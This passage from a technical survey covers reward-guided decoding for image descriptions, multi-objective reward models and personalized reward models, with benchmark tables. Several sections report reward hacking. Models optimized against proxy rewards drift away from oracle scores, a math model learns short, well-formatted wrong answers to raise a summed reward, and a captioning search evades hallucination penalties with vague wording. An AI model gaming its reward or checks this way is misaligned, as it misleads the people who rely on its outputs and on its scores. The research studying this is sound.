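3. A text-embedding model, Sentence-BERT, turns every name on both lists into a vector. A name from the description counts as a match if its similarity to any detected object exceeds 0.5.
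4. The program divides the number of matches by the number of detected objects.

If the detector finds a dog, a ball, a bench and a tree, the description "A dog lies beside a ball" scores 2/4, or 0.5.

This reward needs no comparisons because the definition of completeness already specifies what to count. It still depends indirectly on labelled data, which other researchers used to train the detector and the tagger. The same list of objects would make a poor hallucination reward because the detector found only 56% of the objects in images from COCO, a standard dataset of labelled photographs. Penalising every mention of an unlisted object would therefore penalise many true statements.

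The reward has other weaknesses. Only 63% of the objects the detector reported on COCO were correct, and the tagger was similarly unreliable. The reward doesn't penalize a description for mentioning an object that isn't in the image. It also counts matching words rather than matched objects, so "a dog, a puppy and a hound" could score 0.75 while covering only one of four objects.

### Searching sentence by sentence

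The user chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for the hallucination reward, and the completeness reward gets 1 − w. The search then works as follows:

1. The base model samples k possible next sentences.
2. The program appends each one to the description so far, and both rewards score the resulting text.
3. The program computes w × hallucination reward + (1 − w) × completeness reward for each candidate.
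4. It keeps the candidate with the highest total and returns to step 1, until the base model ends the description.

Suppose the description so far is "A dog lies on the grass", and the detected objects are the same as in the earlier example. The candidate "A red ball lies beside it" gets 0.9 for avoiding hallucinations and 0.5 for completeness. The candidate "A ball, a bench and a man are nearby" mentions a man who isn't in the image. It gets 0.5 for avoiding hallucinations and 0.75 for completeness. At w = 0.75 the totals are 0.80 and 0.56, so the program keeps the first candidate. At w = 0.25 they are 0.60 and 0.69, so it keeps the second.

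Mañas and colleagues score only at the ends of sentences because a fragment can get a low score just for breaking off mid-word. They apply both rewards to the same finished sentence, which also avoids the conflict that can arise when GenARM combines separate reward models token by token.

Most of the extra computation comes from generating k candidates, since the base model writes about k times as much text. Running the candidates in parallel reduces the added time. With LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter base model, greedy decoding took 1.35 seconds per description, k = 10 took 6.79 and k = 30 took 14.78. Hallucinated objects fell from 15.05% of mentions with greedy decoding to 5.76% at k = 10 and 4.53% at k = 30, so most of the reduction came from the first ten candidates.

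The other setting is T, the number of sentences between evaluations. If T exceeds the number of sentences in the description, the method becomes best-of-N. For a five-sentence description with k = 30, the base model writes 150 sentences either way, but the program scores 150 texts at T = 1 and 30 in best-of-N. Each scoring takes one pass through a fairly small model, so the extra evaluations take little compute compared with generation. They are also worthwhile, because five candidates per sentence produced fewer hallucinations than best-of-30.

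MRGD scores only the text written so far, but a sentence can lead the base model to make a mistake later. *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents VisVM, which tries to anticipate this. VisVM estimates how well the current sentence and those likely to follow it match the image, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. With LLaVA-Next-7B, 26.2% of descriptions contained a hallucinated object under VisVM, compared with 28.4% when CLIP scored only the current sentence and 32.4% with greedy decoding. The test used 500 images, so the 2.2-point difference between VisVM and the CLIP search could be chance. Human raters saw a clearer difference, preferring VisVM's descriptions 62% of the time and the CLIP search's 31% of the time.

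Guided decoding also doesn't need to score every candidate at every sentence. The method in *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (Deria, Dukre and colleagues, 2025) first chooses the best of 30 whole descriptions, then searches again only where a sentence matches the image poorly or an object is missing. The paper reports that this is more than four times faster than VisVM's search.

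### Moving the weight

As with ARGS, the reward that steered the text can't be used to judge whether the text improved, because the search keeps whatever that reward scores highest. *CapRL++* (2026) warns that reward models for captions can favour long or short text, and that a captioning model can exploit this bias. Mañas and colleagues instead evaluated the descriptions by checking them against objects that people had labelled.

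For COCO they used CHAIR, a measure from Rohrbach and colleagues. A program finds every mention of 80 kinds of object, including synonyms, and checks each one against the image's labels and human-written captions. An object that appears in neither counts as hallucinated. The second benchmark, *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has 1,004 images with hand-made lists of the visible objects.

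In the table, "false mentions" is the percentage of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and "flawed" is the percentage of descriptions with at least one such object. Recall and coverage are both the percentage of labelled objects that the description mentions. The base model is LLaVA-1.5, with k = 30 and T = 1.

| Method | COCO false mentions | COCO flawed | COCO recall | COCO length | AMBER false mentions | AMBER coverage |
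|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.1 | 48.9 | 81.3 | 90 | 7.6 | 49.3 |
| Greedy, prompt asks for accuracy | 13.5 | 44.0 | 80.4 | 93 | 6.7 | 49.4 |
| CLIP-guided decoding | 9.5 | 37.5 | 80.1 | 89 | 5.1 | 48.3 |
| MRGD, w = 1 | 4.5 | 18.2 | 76.0 | 96 | 3.4 | 52.4 |
| MRGD, w = 0.75 | 4.8 | 19.3 | 76.8 | 96 | 3.2 | 56.7 |
| MRGD, w = 0.5 | 5.3 | 22.5 | 78.6 | 98 | 4.4 | 60.8 |
| MRGD, w = 0.25 | 7.7 | 32.6 | 81.6 | 105 | 6.5 | 63.8 |
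| MRGD, w = 0 | 24.2 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 109 | 14.8 | 64.3 |

The weight works as intended, but as it nears zero, each gain in completeness brings many more false mentions. On COCO, lowering w from 1 to 0.25 adds 5.5 points of recall and 3.1 points of false mentions. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0 adds another 3.7 points of recall but 16.5 points of false mentions. On AMBER, that last step barely improves completeness.

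Some of the damage at w = 0 may come from sampling LLaVA-1.5's candidate sentences at a temperature of 1.0, which produces more improbable words than greedy decoding does. Mañas and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-Vision and SmolVLM-2 at a temperature of 0.2, where w = 0 raised false mentions on COCO by only about one point over greedy decoding. Picking among LLaVA-1.5's samples at random would separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the reward's choices.

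At w = 0.25, MRGD matches greedy decoding's recall on COCO with half the false mentions. On AMBER, even w = 1 beats greedy decoding on both measures. Mañas and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of objects, since the detector found 21.4 per image on COCO and 9.9 on AMBER, which makes completeness scores lower on COCO. Changing how much each matched object adds to the score can change which candidate wins, whereas lowering every candidate's score by the same amount wouldn't. One more matched object adds about 0.05 to the completeness reward on a typical COCO image and 0.10 on an AMBER image. The same w therefore gives completeness less influence on images with more objects, even though both rewards run roughly from 0 to 1.

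The fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5 in the comparison had false-mention rates of at least 5.4% on COCO and 4.4% on AMBER, both higher than MRGD's at w = 1. Mañas and colleagues copied the fine-tuned models' figures from other papers, sometimes without knowing the decoding method, so small differences mean little. They used the same two rewards, without retraining, to guide the other base models. With Llama-3.2-Vision at w = 0.5, false mentions on COCO fell from 5.8% to 4.8% with no change in recall.

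### The hallucination reward alone

A model can avoid false statements by saying less. At w = 1, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions were slightly longer than under greedy decoding but mentioned fewer of COCO's labelled objects. The other two base models wrote less, by 5% for Llama-3.2-Vision and 8% for SmolVLM-2. SmolVLM-2's descriptions were just as short at w = 0.5, so the hallucination reward may not be the only cause of the shortening.

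Length matters because mistakes tend to come late in a description. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an object's position alone could reveal that it was hallucinated. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, a hallucinated object came later than a real one in 83% of random pairings. Cutting off the end of a description would thus lower its hallucination rate without making the model more accurate. Shortening can't explain the result for LLaVA-1.5, whose descriptions grew longer, but it may account for part of the gain with SmolVLM-2.

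One printed example, a photograph of an otter beside two frisbees, does suggest evasion. Greedy decoding named the frisbees but called the animal a brown bear. At w = 1, the description correctly named the otter but called the frisbees "two circular objects". Such vague wording cannot count as a hallucination under CHAIR and only lowers recall. At w = 0, the description mentioned frisbees repeatedly and added a boat that wasn't there.

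Another method with a single hallucination reward also lost some completeness. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained its reward on the base model's own judgements of short phrases. With LLaVA-1.5, false mentions on AMBER fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, and coverage fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. MRGD did better on both measures with the same model at w = 1, with 3.4% false mentions and 52.4% coverage. The paper's table lists 4.4% and 62.5% for MRGD, but those are its results with SmolVLM-2.

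### Errors that the labels miss

The labels are independent of the hallucination reward, but they cover only some of the possible errors. In the otter example, the description at w = 0.5 suggested that the animal was a beaver. CHAIR would miss this error because its 80 kinds of object include bears but not beavers. AMBER also discards any noun outside its own list.

Chen and colleagues point out that CHAIR matches words without regard to context. If a caption says that an empty park would be a good place for people to spend an afternoon, CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. CHAIR also doesn't check the number of objects. In a second example from Mañas and colleagues, the description at w = 0.5 mentions three boats where the picture has one, but CHAIR would count none of them as hallucinations because a boat is present.

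The completeness reward also compares nouns with a list of objects, so it has some of the same blind spots. High recall at low w is therefore weaker evidence of a better description than the drop in hallucinations at high w is. Mañas and colleagues did not ask people which descriptions they preferred. They studied objects mainly because objects are easy to check automatically, and left errors of attribute, number, spatial relation and negation to future work.

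## Learning an overall preference and attribute scores together

Most preference categories have no formula like the one for completeness in image descriptions, so they need labels from people. A comparison label records which of two answers is better, but not why. Annotators can instead rate each answer separately on attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and a reward model can learn to predict every rating. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one model on both kinds of label and argue that each improves what the model learns from the other.

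### Why attribute ratings are scarcer

An attribute model is trained by regression to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and annotators' ratings. If annotators rate an answer 4 for correctness and the model predicts 3.5, that attribute adds 0.25 to the loss. The ratings fix the scale, so a score of 3, unlike a Bradley-Terry reward of 3, means the same thing on every prompt.

Rating attributes takes annotators more work than comparing answers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) has two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so one pair takes ten ratings, while a comparison takes one judgement. At least three people rated each answer, and about half of all the annotations were discarded. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, reached 0.79 for helpfulness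 but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. UltraFeedback has 240,000 rated answers, but its ratings come from GPT-4 and may carry GPT-4's biases.

Careful comparisons also take work to collect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected them for the same answers, and raw agreement was 0.49, about the same as for helpfulness ratings before any cleaning. They then trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label. On RewardBench, regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, the best model trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7, and regression on all five attributes scored 92.4. Differences this small could be due to chance, so adding the other four attributes did not visibly improve accuracy.

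Helpfulness ratings and comparisons contain different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Training on helpfulness ratings first and then on comparisons raised the score to 93.7.

### ArmoRM

The best-known attribute model is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They took a finished Bradley-Terry reward model, froze its backbone, and fitted 19 linear outputs to ratings from eight datasets. A small network called a gate then reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute counts:

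score = sum over attributes of gate weight × (attribute score − λ × verbosity score).

The gate weights form a preference vector determined by the prompt, not the user. Safety can get a large weight for a dangerous request and almost none for a maths problem. The gate learns from ordinary comparisons. The verbosity term was included because most of the attributes correlated strongly with verbosity. Each attribute has its own λ, chosen to remove that correlation on UltraFeedback, but the correlation may well return on other text, including text that guided decoding has selected for high scores.

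ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. But on newer benchmarks, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Diffusion Reward Models* that ArmoRM averages 62.3 and the Bradley-Terry model 64.3. Skywork-Reward-V2, from the series trained on 26 million comparisons, averages 76.9. People have nonetheless used ArmoRM for steering. For example, *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) describes a search that scores candidate rewrites with it.

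### Two heads on one backbone

Zhang and colleagues call their design SMORM. The backbone turns a prompt and a complete answer into a list of features, f. The usual scalar head, with weights w, gives an overall score, and an attribute head has a separate list of weights for each of K attributes. The loss is the sum of two averages:

−log σ(w·f(preferred) − w·f(rejected)), over the comparisons,

plus the squared distance between predicted and actual ratings, over the rated answers.

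Both losses update the backbone, whereas ArmoRM's regression leaves it frozen. The comparisons and the ratings can come from different datasets. After training, one can use the scalar score, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of the two, and a single run of the backbone is enough to compute all three.

Training on attribute ratings can help the scalar head rely less on length. If longer answers tend to win in the comparisons, a scalar model can lower its loss by rewarding length. Ratings label verbosity and correctness separately, so the backbone has to represent them separately, which gives the scalar head a better signal than length. But the loss doesn't require the head to use that signal, and w can still put its weight on verbosity.

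Joint training helps the attribute head because twenty thousand rated answers are a small set for training a backbone. A larger set of comparisons trains the backbone to tell good answers from bad ones, so the ratings are needed mainly to distinguish the attributes from one another.

### What the theorems establish

The paper's Theorem 1 states that once both heads have been fitted perfectly, every answer satisfies

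mean attribute score ≥ c × scalar score − ε,

where c and ε are constants. In words, a high scalar score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. There are three assumptions:

1. The features are bounded, so the length of f never exceeds some number B.
2. Two matrices, Σ_S and Σ_M, are positive definite. Σ_S is the average of ddᵀ, where d is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and Σ_M is the average of ffᵀ over the rated answers. Roughly, the features vary in every direction.
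3. The entries of α = μᵀΣ_M⁻¹C sum to zero or more. Here μ is the average of d, and C is the average product of features and ratings.

In the third assumption, Σ_M⁻¹C is the matrix of the attribute head's regression weights, so α lists how much higher preferred answers score than rejected ones, on average, on each attribute. The assumption is that these differences sum to at least zero. The constant c is their mean divided by the average gap in scalar score. If preferred answers lead by 0.3 in mean attribute score and by 0.6 in scalar score, c is 0.5, and each extra point of scalar score raises the guaranteed minimum by half a point.

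A higher minimum doesn't guarantee a higher mean attribute score. With c at 0.5 and ε at 3, answers with scalar scores of 2 and 1 have minimums of −2 and −2.5, so the first could still have a mean attribute score of 0 and the second a score of 3. Any two bounded scores satisfy such an inequality if ε is large enough, so the theorem is informative only if ε is small. In the proof, ε grows as the variance of the features in their least variable direction shrinks, and thousands of features will hardly vary at all in some directions. The proof also treats the features as given, so it would apply equally to two heads fitted to a frozen backbone and can't explain why joint training helps.

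The average of the five ratings is also an odd measure of quality, because a high verbosity rating in HelpSteer2 only means that an answer is long. A long, wrong answer rated 2 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness, 3 for coherence, 4 for complexity and 4 for verbosity has a mean of 2.8, while a short, correct answer rated 3, 4, 4, 1 and 1 has a mean of 2.6.

Under Theorem 2, joint training should give both heads a smaller squared error with enough data, because the ratings add evidence about the backbone's parameters and so make the estimates less variable. This requires one backbone to be right for both tasks. When Zhang and colleagues weighted the attribute loss at 0.1 or 1 times the comparison loss, both heads did better than heads trained separately. At ten times, the scalar head did slightly worse than one trained alone.

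### Accuracy with and without joint training

The main experiments use two combinations of data. The smaller has 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection, and roughly 20,000 rated answers from HelpSteer2. The larger has 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback and 240,000 rated answers from UltraFeedback. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent. Models labelled "alone" were trained on only the comparisons or only the ratings.

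| Backbone and comparisons | Scalar head alone | Scalar head, joint | Attribute head alone | Attribute head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Joint training improves both heads in every case, usually the attribute head more than the scalar head. With either backbone, the joint scalar head trained on 40,000 comparisons beats the separate one trained on 400,000. But the joint models also had more data, and HelpSteer2 is unusually clean. Adding HelpSteer2's labels as ordinary comparisons might have produced much of the gain. The joint scalar head's lead also shrinks to 0.3 to 1.5 points against the best of the paper's other scalar methods, which used no ratings. The best was always a version of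 GRM, a reward model that also trains on generating text.

A smaller experiment removes the difference in data by converting UltraFeedback's ratings into comparisons and training every model on the same answers. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 backbone, joint training raised the scalar head from 52.9% to 56.4% and the attribute head from 50.0% to 56.3%. On HelpSteer2, the attribute head rose from 51.3% to 56.8%. These are the right comparisons, but the models are barely better than guessing. Elsewhere the paper lists a public reward model with the same backbone at 90.9%, so some part of this training was far from adequate, and the gains may not carry over to stronger baselines.

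The evidence on how the attribute head improves is better. RM-Bench, another benchmark, includes pairs of answers written in the same style, one of which contains an error. Complexity scores should hardly differ within such a pair, but when the attribute head was trained alone, the difference in complexity scores had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness. After joint training, the variances were 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness. The correct answer's average lead in helpfulness rose from 0.08 to 0.43. Errors about style had obscured the differences in substance, and adding preference comparisons to the training removed most of those errors.

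Zhang and colleagues also added an ArmoRM-style gate. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched ArmoRM's 90.4% on RewardBench with 20,000 rated answers instead of 585,400. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0%, compared with 88.8% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 alone. The smaller model also had 40,000 comparisons, so the two models differed in training data as well as size.

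These results do not show that ratings are better labels to collect than comparisons. Wang, He and colleagues trained the same design on each, and it averaged 65.1 across benchmarks with 284,000 rated answers and 65.8 with 273,000 comparisons.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

To test for reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues optimised Gemma 2B's answers against each reward model, using best-of-N with N up to 405 and reinforcement learning with no penalty for moving away from the base model. They scored the results with an oracle, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

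When the reward models were trained on 20,000 Unified-Feedback comparisons, optimizing the ordinary scalar reward led to reward hacking. Under reinforcement learning, the oracle's score rose slowly and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Under best-of-N with a Gemma-based reward model, the oracle's score fell as N grew. With the joint model, the oracle's score kept rising in both cases. However, the oracle was trained on the same dataset as the proxies and may share their errors.

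In a harder test, the comparisons came from a different collection, Skywork, while the prompts and the oracle stayed the same. The researchers kept only those HelpSteer2 ratings whose answers also appeared among the comparisons, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra text. The joint model again did best. Under best-of-N, averaging the scores of separately trained scalar and attribute models did worse than using the scalar model alone, apparently because the attribute model was weaker. With Mistral 7B as the reward model's backbone, the scalar reward showed no clear hacking in this test, although the joint model still scored higher.

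GPT-4o, used as an outside judge, agreed with the oracle. It compared the two models' answers to 500 prompts after reinforcement learning, and chose the model trained with the joint scalar head 75.7% of the time and the one trained with an ordinary scalar reward 23.8% of the time.

Training against the ordinary reward seems to have gone wrong by raising the scores for complexity and verbosity while lowering those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training against the joint model's scalar head raised all five. However, these scores came from the joint model's own attribute head, which shares a backbone with the scalar head, so the second result comes partly from a model scoring text that was optimised for its own backbone.

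### Steering with the two heads

The best-of-N results apply directly to guided decoding, and they favour the joint model. They don't extend to token-by-token steering, because both heads are trained only on complete answers.

An attribute head lets a user change the balance between attributes without running the model again. One run gives every attribute's score, and the preference vector can be applied afterwards, whereas a model conditioned on the vector, such as PARM, has to run again for each new set of weights. But changing the weights has little effect when the attributes' scores are similar. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, and the difference between an answer's two ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.43, so moving 0.3 of the weight from one to the other typically changes the total by only about 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 4. Moving weight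 between helpfulness and verbosity has a much larger effect, because their correlation is only 0.06.

A single total can also rise while the attribute that matters most gets worse. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Each reward measured what it was supposed to, but the model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two points out of three.

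Best-of-N can't drift in this way because the base model doesn't change, but it makes the same choice within a batch. If no draft is both correct and tidy, an equally weighted sum of the scores picks a short, tidy, wrong draft over a correct one that fails on format and length. A program with separate attribute scores can avoid this by discarding drafts below a minimum correctness score before it ranks the rest. The scalar head alone isn't enough to apply this rule, and Theorem 1 doesn't replace it, because any single attribute can still be low when the average is bounded.

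## Reward models for individual users from a few comparisons

An attribute model lets users set their own weights, but few people know how much weight they put on correctness or verbosity. It is easier to ask them which of two answers they prefer. Each person is then treated as a separate preference category, with perhaps 5 to 100 labels instead of thousands. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with language models, each person has only 5.7 conversations on average, as Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*.

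Pooling everyone's labels gives enough data to train a reward model, but opposite tastes cancel out. If half the users prefer formal answers and half prefer casual ones, a shared Bradley-Terry model scores both styles about equally and suits neither group. The usual solution is to assume that people's tastes differ in only a few ways. A developer learns what these are from many users, then fits a few numbers for each new user. Recommender systems use the same assumption to predict film ratings.

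### LoRe: a weighted mix of learned rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write a user's reward as

reward for user u = w1 × R1(answer) + w2 × R2(answer) + … + wB × RB(answer),

where R1 to RB are basis rewards that all users share, and the weights w are non-negative and sum to one. The weights form a preference vector, but nobody chooses the categories or the weights. Training finds both.

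In the experiments, a frozen, already trained reward model turns each answer into 4,096 features, and each basis reward is a weighted sum of those features. Training adjusts the basis rewards and all the users' weights together to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. For a new user, the program keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits only the user's weights. With eight basis rewards, this leaves seven free numbers to fit, compared with 4,096 for a linear reward fitted to that person alone.

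Suppose there are two basis rewards, one for brevity with weight w and one for detail with weight 1 − w. A new user compares a short and a long answer to each of three questions:

| Question | Short answer's lead on brevity | Short answer's lead on detail | Lead for this user | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 | 8w − 4 | short |
| 2 | 2 | −6 | 8w − 6 | long |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 8w − 5 | short |

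If the user never made a mistake, the first choice would put w above 0.5, the second would put it below 0.75, and the third would put it above 0.625. The Bradley-Terry model allows for mistakes, so the true range is wider. If all weights were equally likely beforehand, the estimates develop like this:

| After question | Most likely w | Central 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.95 |
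| 2 | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.52 to 0.91 |

Three answers show that this user probably leans towards brevity, but not how strongly. The chance that w really lies between 0.625 and 0.75 is only about 30%. A single misclick on question 3 would have changed the estimate from 0.73 to 0.52.

LoRe reports only the most likely weights. After one comparison, all the weight is always on the basis reward that most favours the chosen answer. Lee and colleagues criticise such point estimates because they hide how uncertain the weights are.

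### PReF: a user vector and chosen questions

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use almost the same formula. In their method, PReF, a neural network computes J features of an answer, φ1 to φJ, and

reward for user i = λ1 × φ1(answer) + … + λJ × φJ(answer).

Here the user's numbers, λ, can take any value, including negative ones, so a single length feature can serve both people who like long answers and people who dislike them. LoRe needs two basis rewards for this. Doubling every λ doubles every reward gap, which describes someone with the same tastes but stronger preferences. LoRe can't represent that difference because its weights sum to one.

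Doubling every λ and halving every φ leaves the predictions unchanged, and this freedom makes training unstable. To stabilise training, PReF penalises the squares of the λs and starts from a matrix factorisation instead of random numbers. The matrix has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, with a 1 where the user preferred the first answer and a 0 where they preferred the second. Singular value decomposition finds the few patterns that best reproduce the matrix, and these give the starting values for λ and φ. Fitting a new user is easy because the features are already fixed, which leaves an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution.

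The factorisation needs many people to label the same pairs, and few datasets have such labels. In PRISM, no two users share a prompt, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models imitate its participants, which gave 50 preferences per prompt.

PReF also chooses which comparisons each user makes, because some are uninformative. If the short answer led by 2 on both brevity and detail, its lead for the user would be 2 whatever w was, so the user's choice would not help estimate w. PReF looks for the pair whose difference in features points in the direction where the estimate of λ is least certain. With this strategy, 15 comparisons from a user were as informative as more than 40 random ones. Training a separate model for each person took about 25 times as much data as PReF to reach the same performance.

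In one experiment, 28 volunteers each answered 15 questions and then compared personalised answers with GPT-4o's default ones in 15 more. They preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is one of the few tests in this literature in which the same person supplied the labels and judged the new text. However, the volunteers may have liked something in the steered answers that most people like. Steering with another volunteer's λ would show how much of the gain was personal. *VISTA* (2026), which infers a user's values from a few survey answers, uses a similar control, subtracting the effect of shuffled user data.

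### VPL and PAL

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), which replaces the fitting step with a second network, called an encoder. The encoder takes a user's labelled comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that describes the user. The reward model takes both the answer and z as input. Training adjusts the two networks together, with a penalty that keeps the distribution of z close to a standard distribution. Adapting to a new user takes only one run of the encoder, which took 0.2 milliseconds in Lee and colleagues' tests, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for LoRe, PReF and PAL.

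VPL's reward model can learn to ignore z, a failure called posterior collapse. It then becomes a single reward model shared by all users. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the collapse partly to noisy labels and partly to the reward model's ability to predict most labels from the text of the answers alone. The paper proposes reversing all of a user's labels to create an imaginary user with opposite preferences, then training the encoder to distinguish the two users.

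*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each user as an ideal point in a space of answers, and an answer's reward rises as it gets closer to that point. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes learned from earlier users, so the model again has to learn only K weights for a new user. Because the reward depends on distance, it can capture a preference for a moderate amount of something. A weighted sum of features can do this only if one of the features already measures moderation, since it otherwise always favours more or always favours less. Chen, Rege and colleagues found that using more prototypes requires more comparisons from each new user. With too few comparisons per training user, modelling different tastes did worse than assuming that all users share one.

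### Claimed accuracy and a rerun

The table gives each paper's results on held-out comparisons. VPL's test users are of the same types as its training users, while the other papers test on new people or new simulated users.

| Method and test | Comparisons per user | Shared reward | Personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, very diverse simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
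| LoRe, PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| VPL, two simulated types of user | 2 to 8 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| VPL, four simulated types of user | 2 to 8 | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| PAL, Reddit summaries | 0 | 59.2% | 59.5% |

The results with simulated users are weak evidence of how much real people differ. LoRe's simulated users score answers with a random mix of ten existing reward models, which is the structure that LoRe assumes. Each of VPL's simulated users prefers one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all these users agreed, so a reward model shared by all users can hardly beat chance on the remaining pairs.

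On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead over the shared reward fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each earlier user supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100. PAL gained almost nothing there, but it couldn't personalise for new users because it treated each one as the average of earlier users. Its accuracy for earlier users, whose weights it had fitted, was also about the same with one prototype as with five or ten. Chen, Rege and colleagues suggest that differences in taste are hidden in datasets like this one because the labellers had to follow a strict rubric.

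PReF's main measure is how often a language model acting as the user prefers the steered answer to the original. With 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as a liking for concise answers, the results were:

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL does as well as PReF with five answers but stops improving after ten. Bose and colleagues also found that extra comparisons hardly changed VPL's predictions.

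Lee and colleagues reran all four methods on one small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as baselines for their own method, VRF, which represents each user by a distribution instead of a point. For new PRISM users, the shared reward was right 60.2% of the time, LoRe 59.7%, VPL 58.8% and PAL 60.8%. VRF reached 61.6%, only 1.4 points above the shared reward. LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM disappeared, perhaps partly because Bose and colleagues had started from the features of a strong finished reward model. On the very diverse simulated users, the shared reward beat all four older methods, and PReF's accuracy fell from 94.4% for earlier users to 81.1% for new ones.

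All four methods assume that a new user's tastes are combinations of the patterns found in training. When they aren't, a drop like PReF's can occur. If earlier users differed only in how much they liked brevity and formality, the model could not learn that a new user likes rhymes, even from a thousand comparisons. It would instead fit the mix of brevity and formality that best matches the user's choices. The methods also assume that a person's labels are consistent, and five labels give little chance to detect inconsistency. *PerSPL* (2026) adds to a user's few labels by having the personal reward model label more pairs and training on the ones it labels confidently. This adds no new information about the user, so the training could reinforce an early mistake.

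### PAD: stating the preference in words

Some users have no labelled comparisons. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the user state a preference in words, such as a wish for expert and creative answers. A single reward model uses the statement and the text so far to score each candidate for the next token.

PAD starts with two copies of Llama-3-8B. One stays unchanged as a reference, and the other learns from comparisons. The features of a token are the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities, much as in ImplicitPRM. An added layer turns the stated preference p into weights w(p). As in ARGS, the program keeps whichever of the base model's ten most probable tokens has the highest

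log(base probability) + beta × w(p) · log(trained probability / reference probability),

where the dot means a weighted sum over features and a larger beta means stronger steering. Training has two stages. The weights are the same for everyone while the backbone learns general features, and then the backbone stays frozen while the added layer learns how the weights depend on the preference. The comparisons come from public datasets, with a made-up user preference placed before each instruction.

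The obvious alternative is to put the preference in the base model's prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's answers to the base model's, averaged over helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The methods targeted either one preference at a time or all three together.

| Method | P-Soups prompts, one | P-Soups prompts, three | HelpSteer2 prompts, one | HelpSteer2 prompts, three |
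|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference in the prompt | 78% | 76% | 75% | 60% |
| PAD | 84% | 78% | 80% | 69% |

PAD beat prompting by 2 to 9 points, a modest gain given that it took two to three times as long to generate text and used 17 gigabytes more memory. It also beat prompting on all eight combinations of three preferences that were absent from its training data, including "expert" and "creative".

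Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that PAD's loss in expected reward on a new preference is at most proportional to the distance between that preference's weights and the nearest weights for which the best way of generating text is already known. Like LoRe, then, PAD works well for a new user who resembles an earlier one. The bound takes the new weights as given, so it doesn't cover mistakes in turning words into weights.

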